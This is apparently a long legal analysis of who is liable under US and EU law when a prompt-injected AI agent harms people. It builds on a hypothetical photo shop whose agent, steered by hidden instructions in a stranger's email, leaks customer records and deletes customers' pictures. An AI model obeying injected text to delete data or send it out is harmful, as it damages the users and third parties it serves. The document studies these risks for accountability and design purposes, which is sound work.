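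An agent vendor would rely on both cases. But the gap in an agent's protection is much harder to see than the open sides of a vest, and the shop probably never chose the agent over a safer one. The customers can also propose something narrower than CaMeL. Suppose only 40 of the 20,000 messages the agent sends each year contain more than 50 customers' details. The vendor could make the agent hold those 40 until the owner approves them. At three minutes each, approvals would take two hours a year, worth perhaps €50. The leak cost €120,000 in investigation, notices and fraud, so the limit pays for itself if it prevents one such leak in 2,400 years. An attacker could divide the list among many small messages, so the software would also have to count the total number of customers across messages. Even so, a jury would struggle to see what usefulness the vendor preserved by leaving the limit out.

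Vendors may answer that their agents already include such controls and that the shop left them off. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing bus injured a driver at a depot whose owner had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm because of the noise. New York's highest court held the maker not liable because the buyer knew the product well, knew about the option, could use the bus safely without it in normal conditions, and was in a position to weigh the risk. A large company with a security team might meet that description. A photo shop that clicked through a set-up screen does not, and if the agent shipped with approvals switched off, the vendor made that choice.

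Bryan Choi, a law professor who advises on the American Law Institute's AI project, argued in a 2019 article, *Crashworthy Code*, that software inevitably fails and the law should ask how well its makers contained the damage. Many courts have taken a similar approach to cars since *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). Carmakers cannot prevent every collision, but these courts require them to design cars that protect people reasonably well when one happens. Under Choi's approach, the defect in an agent would be that a successful injection could reach the whole customer list or a folder with no backup. A vendor could not rebut that claim just by replying that no model resists every attack.

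### Does a warning about injection suffice?

Product law also treats missing or poor warnings as a defect. Under the Third Restatement, a claimant must show that reasonable instructions would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without them. The vendor could hardly argue that hidden text is an obvious danger.

The warning's wording will matter, because a shopkeeper would not learn from "AI can make mistakes" that a stranger's email might make the agent empty a folder. A useful warning would describe that risk and name the settings that limit the damage. The vendor could argue that the shop would have ignored even an adequate warning, although some states let a jury presume that people heed one.

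A good warning does not excuse a bad design, however. The Third Restatement's comments say that a maker should design out a danger when it reasonably can, because people forget warnings or never see them. The photo shop's customers had no chance to read one. The model developer's warning counts for more than the vendor's, because the developer warns a software company, while the vendor warns a photo shop that cannot fix a language model.

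### Deleted pictures and leaked records

Customers may recover little under product liability law even if the agent is clearly defective. Strict liability covers injury to people and damage to property, which section 402A calls "physical harm". In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that, in maritime cases, a commercial buyer cannot sue in tort when a defective product damages only itself. Most states follow a similar rule. The buyer can still claim under the contract, but tort claims are limited to harm to people and to "other property".

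What counts as other property depends on what the seller supplied. In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), a defective fishing boat caught fire and sank, and the Supreme Court treated the skiff and net that its first owner had added as other property. By analogy, the photo shop's accounts and its customers' pictures would be other property, because the vendor didn't supply them and other people put them within the agent's reach.

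It is unclear whether a file is property that a defect can damage. *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994) is a discouraging precedent for plaintiffs. A disk drive failed in a trucking company's computer and destroyed the data entered since the last backup. A federal appeals court applying Minnesota law held that the economic loss rule barred the company's tort claims, including those for the lost data. A company that buys a computer can foresee such a loss and bargain over it, and the photo shop could have done the same with its vendor. The shop's customers could not, so a judge would have less reason to bar their tort claims. Courts have also split on whether electronic records are property in insurance and conversion cases, and the favorable rulings would help the customers argue that a picture is property whether it is on paper or on a disk.

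If the customers win that argument, they can also claim the financial losses that follow from the deletion, as they could in negligence.

| Photo shop loss | Amount | Likely position under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' cost of restoring pictures | €30,000 | Covered if the court treats files as property |
| Shop's cost of rebuilding accounts | €30,000 | Same question, with the shop's contract as a further obstacle |
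| Shop's lost trade | €120,000 | Covered only as far as it follows from the deleted accounts |
| Investigation and notices | €80,000 | Almost certainly not covered, since most of it follows from the leak |
| Customers' fraud losses | €40,000 | Almost certainly not covered |

Strict liability can cover a leak that leads to physical harm. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an information broker sold a woman's workplace address to a man who then killed her there. New Hampshire's highest court held that the broker could owe a duty of care to someone whose details it sold. That was a negligence case, but a death is the kind of harm that strict liability covers. If the photo shop's agent sent a customer's address to a stalker who then killed her, the family could argue that a defect caused the death, but would still have to show that such a crime was foreseeable. It is less clear whether strict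 liability covers the loss when an agent sends away cryptocurrency, as Bankrbot did. The owner no longer has the tokens, so the loss looks more like theft than copying, but a court might still call it purely financial.

### Should liability be strict?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also thought ordinary tort law flexible enough to apply to AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University has argued for strict liability for some dangerous AI activities, though mainly with disasters much larger than leaked or deleted data in mind. Catherine Sharkey of New York University favours product liability for AI because it can place the cost on whoever can most cheaply avoid the harm.

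The case for strict liability in injection cases is largely that fault is expensive to prove. Few of the customers lost enough to justify paying an expert to study a vendor's engineering. The vendor can also spread the cost of compensation across its clients. If 1% of its clients each year had an incident like the photo shop's, compensating their customers in full would cost €700 per client, or about 12% on top of the €6,000 fee. A vendor with better controls could charge less, which would reward it for building them.

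Choi has argued for negligence in AI cases generally, because it directs attention to the people who build and manage these systems. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* also gives a qualified defence of negligence, as the main basis of liability for companies that develop and release foundation models. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that supporters of strict liability overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance. Abstracts of both papers appear on The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

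Injection makes the insurance objection stronger. Insurers can cover burglaries because they don't all happen at once, but a hidden instruction that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on others. If the vendor had 10,000 clients like the photo shop and an attacker reached them all, the customers' losses would come to €700 million. An insurer might exclude that risk or charge a small vendor more than it could pay. But a vendor found negligent could owe the same amount, so the objection supports a limit on total liability as much as a return to negligence.

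Strict liability may also help customers less than its name suggests. If a court must still compare the agent with a reasonable alternative design, customers will need much of the expert evidence that strict liability was meant to spare them. They would gain most in states that use the consumer expectations test or make the vendor justify its design.

### The American Law Institute's project

Judges may get some guidance from an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI, which started in October 2024 and is led by the law professors Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The institute, which wrote the Restatements, calls the work "principles" because there are still too few decisions to restate. In Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Geistfeld describes the aim as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this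 new technology, would require". The institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists participants including Kuhl, Sharkey and Choi, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The project is far from finished. The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) describes Preliminary Draft No. 2, which participants were due to discuss on 26 June, with the next meeting set for 30 October. The draft has three sections on the distinction between products and services but does not yet cover the definitions of defect. The project is limited to bodily injury and property damage, and leaves privacy to other work. The finished principles may therefore not cover the photo shop's leaked records, and may cover its deleted pictures only if they count as property.

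### The AI LEAD Act and other bills

The AI LEAD Act, introduced on 29 September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would settle most of these points if Congress passed it. Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, and asks why parents should be able to sue over the car but not the AI.

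The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would class every AI system as a product and let victims sue its developer for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises or a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The developer would be liable for such a condition even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill's definition of a developer covers anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies the system, so it would include both the photo shop's vendor and its model developer.

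The bill would make the biggest difference to the leak. It counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, so a claim for the €40,000 lost to fraud would no longer require damaged property. It would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, so the €6,000 cap might not hold. The shop would face a claim under the bill mainly if it had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. The shop might not be able to sue, because the bill gives that right to individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers, and does not mention companies. However, the heading of the main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer".

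Its test for defective design also depends on the type of claim. A claimant who alleges careless design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The separate strict liability provision does not mention an alternative and applies if the product was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. Lawyers would argue over whether strict liability claimants must prove an alternative too. If not, the photo shop's customers could win without proposing one. A jury could also infer a careless-design defect from an incident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, unless something else was the sole cause. The attacker was plainly one cause, so the parties would argue over whether the attacker was the only one.

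According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the AI LEAD Act would apply to suits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier, so it could matter to victims of today's incidents. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* places the bill with the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it only as introduced. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

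Some of its ideas have spread, and its headings on developers, deployers and unfair limits on liability reappear in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from Senator Blackburn's office. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft as a move towards product liability that would override some state AI rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would classify the most advanced models as products and allow joint liability along the supply chain.

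Senator Josh Hawley told a September 2026 hearing that AI agents are "a product". But the bill he announced that week would, according to Roll Call, make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced the bill and that it concerns hacking incidents. The bill probably would not cover a shop's agent that had permission to open every file it leaked.

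Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is closer to the photo shop's case. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties, such as the shop's customers, to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm.

A wider Senate bill could instead weaken claims against vendors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, the bill could override California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy. General negligence and product liability law might survive because states did not write it for AI, but vendors would have a strong reason to argue that the new federal duty had replaced it.

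## When does the EU's new product liability law treat such an agent as defective?

If the photo shop were in the European Union, its customers would not have to argue over whether an agent is a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product and imposes strict liability. Only natural persons can claim, and the law covers destroyed private data but not a leak by itself, so the obvious claimants are the customers whose pictures the agent deleted.

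The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. As printed in 2024, Article 2 read "after 9 December", while Article 21 kept the 1985 directive for products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither directive covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in Article 2 in May.

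An agent launched earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. But vendors change their agents constantly, and Recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as newly marketed when it is changed. Where safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it adds to the danger and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. Giving an email summariser the power to delete files would probably qualify, but moving it to the next version of the same language model probably would not, because the vendor will have planned for that. It is less clear which directive applies if a shop subscribes in January 2027 to a cloud agent launched in 2025, because each physical item has its own date and a cloud agent has no separate items.

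### Product or service?

Calling an agent a service, as vendors usually do, will not by itself protect them from liability. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that guide courts in reading the directive's articles, treats software as a product whether the customer installs it, reaches it through the cloud or pays for it as "software-as-a-service". Under Recital 17, however, services as such are outside the directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what a directive means, has not yet decided how to distinguish products from services in the case of software.

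The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a way to draw it. The Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on improving European law, would ask who is using the software. A dealer who sells a car supplies a product, which the buyer then uses. A taxi company uses the car itself and supplies a service. For software, the Institute suggests four criteria:

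- who decides to use this particular software for the purpose, instead of some other means
- who decides when, how often and in what circumstances it runs
- who feeds it prompts, commands or other data
- who has the main responsibility for human oversight of its output

The Institute had chatbots and social media in mind and calls its view tentative. An unattended agent fits some of the criteria awkwardly.

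The shop clearly chose the software, since it picked this agent over a clerk or a rival program. It also decided that the agent would work at night. Nobody makes decisions during the night. The agent runs on a schedule, and what it does next depends on whatever has arrived in the mailbox. One of the Institute's illustrations treats the buyer of a self-driving car as the car's user even though the car does the driving. On that view, an agent's autonomy would not turn it into the vendor's service.

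Input is the strangest criterion to apply. The shop connected the mailbox and gave the agent its standing tasks, but strangers wrote most of what the agent read, and the attacker wrote the text that did the harm. The Institute's question is meant to separate a provider from its customer, and the attacker is neither. The vendor did not supply the hostile email either, so the email gives a court no reason to see the vendor as the user.

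Nobody checked the agent's output. The shop's owner would have been the first person to look, the next morning, which points weakly to the shop. If the vendor employed people to review suspicious actions overnight, this criterion would point to the vendor. A vendor that supervises its agents closely could then look more like a service provider, and so be less exposed to strict liability, than one that ignores them. A court could avoid this odd result by giving the other three criteria more weight.

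On balance, the agent is a product in a claim against the vendor, but the shop is not necessarily liable under the same law. When a hospital uses a developer's medical AI, the Institute regards the AI as a product for the developer's liability and the hospital's use of it as a service. The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *CHU Besançon* (2011), where a defective heated mattress burned a patient during surgery. The product liability directive did not govern the hospital's liability because the hospital had not made the mattress. The photo shop's customers would have to sue the shop under national fault rules or their contracts.

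Some vendors sell something closer to a service than a product. A company might offer to handle a shop's inbox overnight, choose the software itself and have its own staff watch the results. The shop's customers could then rely on *Veedfald* (2001), in which a Danish hospital had made a fluid for flushing a donor kidney and the fluid ruined the kidney. The Court of Justice applied product liability although the hospital had never sold the fluid. Article 4 of the new directive also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as its manufacturer. The Institute thinks the Court might refuse to extend *Veedfald* to software closely interwoven with a service. It also considers treating the vendor's app as the product and the rest as a "related service" that belongs to it, but asks whether that is too far-fetched.

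Information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to the advice. An agent that merely displayed the attacker's email would be in much the same position as the newspaper, but if it deletes a folder because of the email, the software itself does the deleting.

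### Who counts as the manufacturer?

Article 4 defines a manufacturer as a company that develops a product, has somebody else make it, or sells it under its own name. A vendor that puts its brand on another firm's agent is therefore a manufacturer.

The model developer can be liable too. Article 8 covers the maker of a defective component if the vendor agreed to include it and it made the whole product defective. Components include digital services that a product needs in order to work, so it should not matter that the developer runs the model on its own servers. Under Article 12, the customers could collect full compensation from either company and leave the two to divide the cost.

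A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the vendor's instructions. The model's developer therefore has a good defence if the court finds that the defect lies in the agent's unlimited permission, but not if it lies in the model's openness to injected content.

Many vendors and developers are American. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, claimants can also sue its importer and its authorised representative under Article 8. A shop that subscribes directly over the internet may not have dealt with either, and it does not become an importer just by using the agent, so its customers might have to sue a company overseas.

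The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who give away an agent framework are therefore not liable under it, but a vendor that builds the framework into a commercial agent is liable for the framework's defects (Recital 15). The exemption is less certain for open-weight models, because a company may publish a model for free in order to sell hosting or support, and a court could call that commercial.

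The photo shop could itself become a manufacturer by building its own agent, which is no longer unusual for a small business. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications professional, describes building tools with Claude Code and argues that the new liability rules matter more than the EU's AI Act for small firms that write software. A deployer that substantially modifies someone else's agent and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. Changing the settings the vendor provides should not count as a substantial modification, since the vendor must have foreseen those changes.

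### What safety can the public expect?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Recital 30 makes this an objective test of what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a particular customer's beliefs about the shop's software do not matter.

Unlike in many American states, the customers do not have to propose a better design. On the Institute's reading, a court may only need to ask, without looking at the code, whether the product poses a risk that people can reasonably expect it not to pose. But lawyers disagree about whether a court may weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit, and only the Court of Justice can settle this. Under the 1985 directive, whose test was almost the same, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked in 2009 what design measures a carmaker could reasonably have taken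 against airbags that fired without a collision.

*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) concerned patients whom English hospitals had given blood infected with hepatitis C, some of it before any screening test existed. The judge held that the blood was defective because the public did not expect infected blood, and refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the infection. Later English judges have been more willing to consider this. If a European court took the 2001 approach to agents, the vendor could not defend itself by arguing that no known safeguard stops every injection.

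Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, and several of those it lists could count against the vendor. The vendor sold the agent to read mail from strangers, and hostile mail is a foreseeable part of that use. Courts must also consider the needs of the intended users, who include shops without security staff. Foreseeable use includes some misuse. Recital 31 gives the example of machine operators who lose concentration, and a shop owner who clicks through a set-up screen without reading it is not very different.

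The court must also consider how other products that people will use with the agent, such as a mail program and a file store, could foreseeably affect it. Strictly, that provision is about products, and an email is not a product. The Institute reads it more broadly, as including protection against other software, other devices and corrupt data, which would fit injected content well. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". The recital is mostly about systems that learn after the sale, whereas the photo shop's agent changed its behaviour after a single email. Still, a judge might see little reason to treat a sudden change more leniently than a gradual one.

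If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with the smoke alarm in Recital 33, the court also considers any failure to prevent it. A vendor that sells a filter as a way to "stop" prompt injection, the kind of promise David C of the NCSC warned about, would invite a claim each time the filter missed an injection.

Article 7(3) favours vendors. Under it, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or because the manufacturer later releases an update. The customers would therefore need more evidence than the fact that the best model in the Google DeepMind tests resisted far more attacks than open-weight models did. A vendor that fixes its agent the day after the attack also does not thereby admit that the old version was defective.

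Warnings help vendors less. Recital 31 states that warnings cannot make "an otherwise defective product safe", and that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A line in the terms telling users that the agent may follow hidden instructions would therefore not be enough. The vendor's own instructions still count among the circumstances, so clearly telling shops to keep irreplaceable files out of the agent's reach would slightly change what people can expect of it. This argument is weaker against the photo shop's customers, who never saw any instructions.

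The Institute warns that damage alone does not prove a defect, because the public is entitled to a certain level of safety, not absolute safety. It observes that defects are exceptions in ordinary goods, while errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. It expects courts to find the right threshold especially hard to set when the technology is changing quickly.

A vendor could build a credible defence on that. The customers would answer, as they would in an American court, that the real fault was letting one email permanently delete their pictures. Put that way, the claim does not require the agent to be absolutely safe.

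If one shop's customer won such a case, other customers would benefit. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice allowed courts to treat a pacemaker as defective because it belonged to a group with a potential defect, without proof that the device itself was faulty. Recital 30 extends the idea to any product from the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of an agent are more alike than pacemakers, though a vendor could argue that its clients' different permissions make the copies different products in practice.

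### Cybersecurity law as a safety standard

A product is also defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires, and courts must consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". Under Article 10, a court presumes a defect if the customers show that the agent did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage they suffered. Two EU laws could provide such requirements, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet.

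| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |
| 9 December 2026 | The new product liability rules, for products launched from that day |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
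| 11 December 2027 | Main security duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Products must have a secure default configuration, offer attackers few ways in, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. They must also record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, unless the user opts out. An agent that shipped with every permission enabled and no way to restore files would have trouble meeting those requirements, and its customers could then rely on the presumption of defectiveness.

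Products must also reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the industry knows that hidden text can steer a language model. Read literally, the rule might keep all agents that read outside text off the market. But its application depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and regulators will more likely ask whether the vendor has dealt with known ways of exploiting the weakness.

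The Act mainly covers products that customers install and the remote processing those products need. An agent that exists only as a cloud service may fall outside the Act but still be a product under the liability directive. If a shop used such an agent, its customers would have to show that the agent was less safe than the public can expect, and could not point to a breach of the Act to support their claim.

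The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is less likely to help the photo shop's customers. Its rules for high-risk systems fit injected content closely, since they require logs, human oversight, and resistance to outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour. But they apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so they would cover an agent that screens job applications but not one that answers questions about prints. The duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models concern large-scale risks more than leaked or deleted data at a single shop.

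In the meantime, a court can still use the Cyber Resilience Act as evidence of what people may expect. A vendor would reply that the legislature gave manufacturers until December 2027 to comply, so the public cannot be entitled to the same protection a year earlier.

### Updates after the sale

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect comes from software, or from a lack of updates needed for safety, and its cause is still within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, being able to supply updates is enough to count as control.

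A cloud vendor has that ability for as long as the subscription lasts. The court then judges the agent's safety as of when the vendor's control ends, not only as of launch. This matters for prompt injection because attackers improve, so a vendor could not defend itself over an October attack by citing test results from January.

According to Recital 51, the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary security update is liable for the resulting damage, except where the owner did not install an update that the manufacturer supplied. With a cloud agent, the shop has nothing to install. If the agent ran on the shop's computer and the owner had ignored an update for months, the vendor could use the exception against a claim about missing updates. The exception would be less useful if the customers showed that the agent was already defective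 when the vendor first sold it.

The customers have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. Their right to sue generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, although a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### Getting the logs and proving the defect

The customers must prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. Most of the evidence is on other people's computers, and courts in many European countries have traditionally had limited powers to make an opponent hand over documents. Under Article 9, once claimants have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A letter from the shop explaining what happened to the pictures might well be enough to make the claim plausible.

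A court could order the vendor to disclose the log of the agent's steps, including the email as the model received it, the commands that followed, and which files were deleted and when. The order could also cover the permission settings, any alerts from filters, and the vendor's own injection tests. Recital 42 allows courts to require new documents compiled from existing records, such as a list of other clients whose agents received the same email. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. The vendor might therefore have to disclose an email in which a company lawyer had urged it to add a confirmation step.

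Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. The vendor can also request evidence, such as whether customers still had the pictures on their phones. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the agent ran on the shop's computer and the customers sued only the vendor, the shop would hold the log without being a party to the case, and Recital 43 leaves requests to third parties to national law. The shop would probably hand over the log willingly, unless the log showed that the owner had switched off approvals.

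If the vendor fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect when a product breaks a safety rule, and under Recital 46 this includes lacking the logging the law requires. No logging requirement covers the photo shop's agent today, so a vendor that never kept logs might be better off than one that kept them carefully. The Cyber Resilience Act's logging requirement should reduce that advantage from December 2027, at least for agents within its scope.

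A court also presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding, which is the recital's example. The Institute notes that this requires some idea of what the product should never do. The customers would say that an agent for answering mail should never empty a folder because a stranger told it to. The vendor would reply that deleting folders is one of the agent's functions, and that it worked as built on an instruction that turned out to be false. The log would be relevant because it could show that the command came from an outsider's email and not from the owner.

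Under Article 10(4), a court must presume a defect if technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove after disclosure and the customers show that it is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes proof hard. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on failures in autonomous systems, nevertheless predicts difficulty in deciding what "defect" means for complex, adaptive systems. The presumption makes facts easier to prove but does not settle how much resistance to injection the public can expect.

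Causation should be easier to prove. Once the customers have established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Lost files are what one would expect from an agent that follows strangers' commands to delete. The Institute sees harder problems where software only prompts a person to do something harmful, because national laws differ on the effect of that person's decision. With an unattended agent, no person makes a decision between the output and the deletion. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions.

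### The vendor's defences

A vendor may try the development-risk defence in Article 11, which applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was within the manufacturer's control. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a vendor's own ignorance does not establish the defence.

Prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022, so the vendor could argue only that nobody knew about the particular wording in this email. The defence applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect, so being unable to cure it is not enough. In the hepatitis case the English judge took this view and refused the defence, because doctors already knew that donated blood could carry the infection even when they could not tell which bags did. The same reasoning would leave the vendor of an agent with little to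 argue. The defence would be more likely to succeed for a weakness that no researcher had described.

Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may extend liability for specific types of product on public-interest grounds. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that would make it easier for claimants to trigger the presumption for excessive difficulty. The directive is supposed to produce the same protection across the EU, so a vendor may challenge that wording in court.

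A manufacturer is also not liable if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but this exemption is unlikely to apply here because probably no law requires an agent to follow instructions in hidden text.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability for a defective agent is not reduced when a third party, such as an attacker, also helped cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, which describes prompt injection almost exactly. American claimants have to persuade a court that the crime was foreseeable enough to leave the vendor responsible, but claimants under the directive mostly avoid that argument. The vendor would instead have to argue that the agent was not defective and that the attacker alone caused the loss.

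The shop's carelessness does not reduce the customers' claim either, because to them the shop is another third party. The vendor would have to pay them in full and then pursue the shop under national law, if it could. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the claimant was at fault. The directive's example is a person who carelessly fails to install an update, so someone who ignored updates for months before their personal agent deleted the family photographs could lose part of the claim. The vendor might argue that the shop's customers should have kept copies, but people who pay a business to store pictures can fairly expect it to look after them.

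### Which countries have the law in place?

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states should have in force by 9 December 2026. The law firm Covington (2025) keeps its online summary up to date, and in August it listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted theirs. Reed Smith's count at about the same time matched this and also included twelve countries with draft laws. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

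Germany has since joined them. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the bill had passed. Nicolas reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Reed Smith had expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the autumn as well. Austria will be late. Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that consultation on the draft had ended on 12 November and no government bill had reached parliament.

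Victims could lose their claim against a vendor if their country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, and nobody can enforce it directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law to match it as far as they can, but Austria's current statute defines a product as a physical thing, which gives them little room to count an agent in the cloud as one. An Austrian customer might be left with a claim against the state for missing the deadline, which is harder to win than a claim against a vendor.

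Even where the new law is in place, its rules on disclosure and presumptions apply only to claims about defective products. Customers who sue the shop for carelessness must rely on ordinary national procedure. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make evidence and proof easier in fault claims as well. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, it formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A year later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back.

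## Which losses from leaked and deleted data does EU law compensate?

Customers who prove that the photo shop's agent was defective can recover only for certain kinds of harm. Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains a closed list:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
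- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes

If a loss is on the list of compensable damage, the vendor must also compensate the resulting financial losses, calculated under national law. Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has compensated someone may take over that person's claim. Recital 24 rules out liability for pure economic loss or a privacy infringement alone.

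A leaked file is still intact, so the entry on data does not cover leaks. The European Law Institute reads that entry as covering destruction and corruption, but not disclosure, copying or unauthorised access.

### Three losses

Suppose a parent runs an agent on the family's mail and folders, and injected content makes it delete ten years of private pictures. The new directive covers this loss. If a recovery firm charges €600 to get the pictures back, the vendor owes €600. The 1985 directive excluded property damage below €500, but the new one has no minimum, which matters when many people each lose a little. Under Recital 20, there may be no financial loss if the parent can restore the pictures for free, for instance from a backup or because the vendor recovers them.

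A vendor might owe €600 for deleted pictures that a specialist could rescue but close to nothing for pictures lost for good. The lost pictures have almost no market price, and the vendor owes money for the distress only if national law allows it. German law largely reserves such payments for harm to a person's body, health or freedom.

The directive does not cover the photo shop's deleted accounts. A company cannot claim under it, and an owner who trades in their own name could not recover for the accounts either, because they are professional data. The €120,000 of lost trade results from the deletion, so it is excluded too. The rule is stricter for data than for property. The directive covers damage to a laptop used for both work and family, but not the loss of a calendar that mixes client meetings with school holidays. The reason given in Recital 22 is the risk of too many lawsuits.

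The claim over the leaked customer list fails for a different reason, which is that the €40,000 customers lost to fraud is pure economic loss. American courts also often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence. The Institute gives the example of savings reduced by flawed investment software. Cryptocurrency that an agent sends to a thief would probably be excluded too, because the thief takes the tokens without damaging or destroying them.

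### Illness caused by a leak

A leak victim might still claim under the entry on personal injury. If a customer develops an anxiety disorder after a stranger misuses their details, the vendor could owe the cost of therapy and lost earnings. Recital 21 requires a medically recognised and certified condition that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment, which excludes anxiety or negative feelings below that threshold. The Institute thinks this wording may be narrower than some national ideas of injury.

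Few of the 2,000 customers would meet this test. Those who did would have to show that the leak caused their illness, and the vendor would look for other causes in their medical history. The vendor could also argue that the safety people expect from a mail agent has nothing to do with their mental health, though this would be less convincing if the agent leaked something more sensitive than a list of print orders, such as a clinic's patient notes. Physical injury would be simpler to claim. If a stalker used a leaked address to find and injure a customer, the injury would be on the list of compensable damage even though the leak itself was not.

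### Private pictures held by a business

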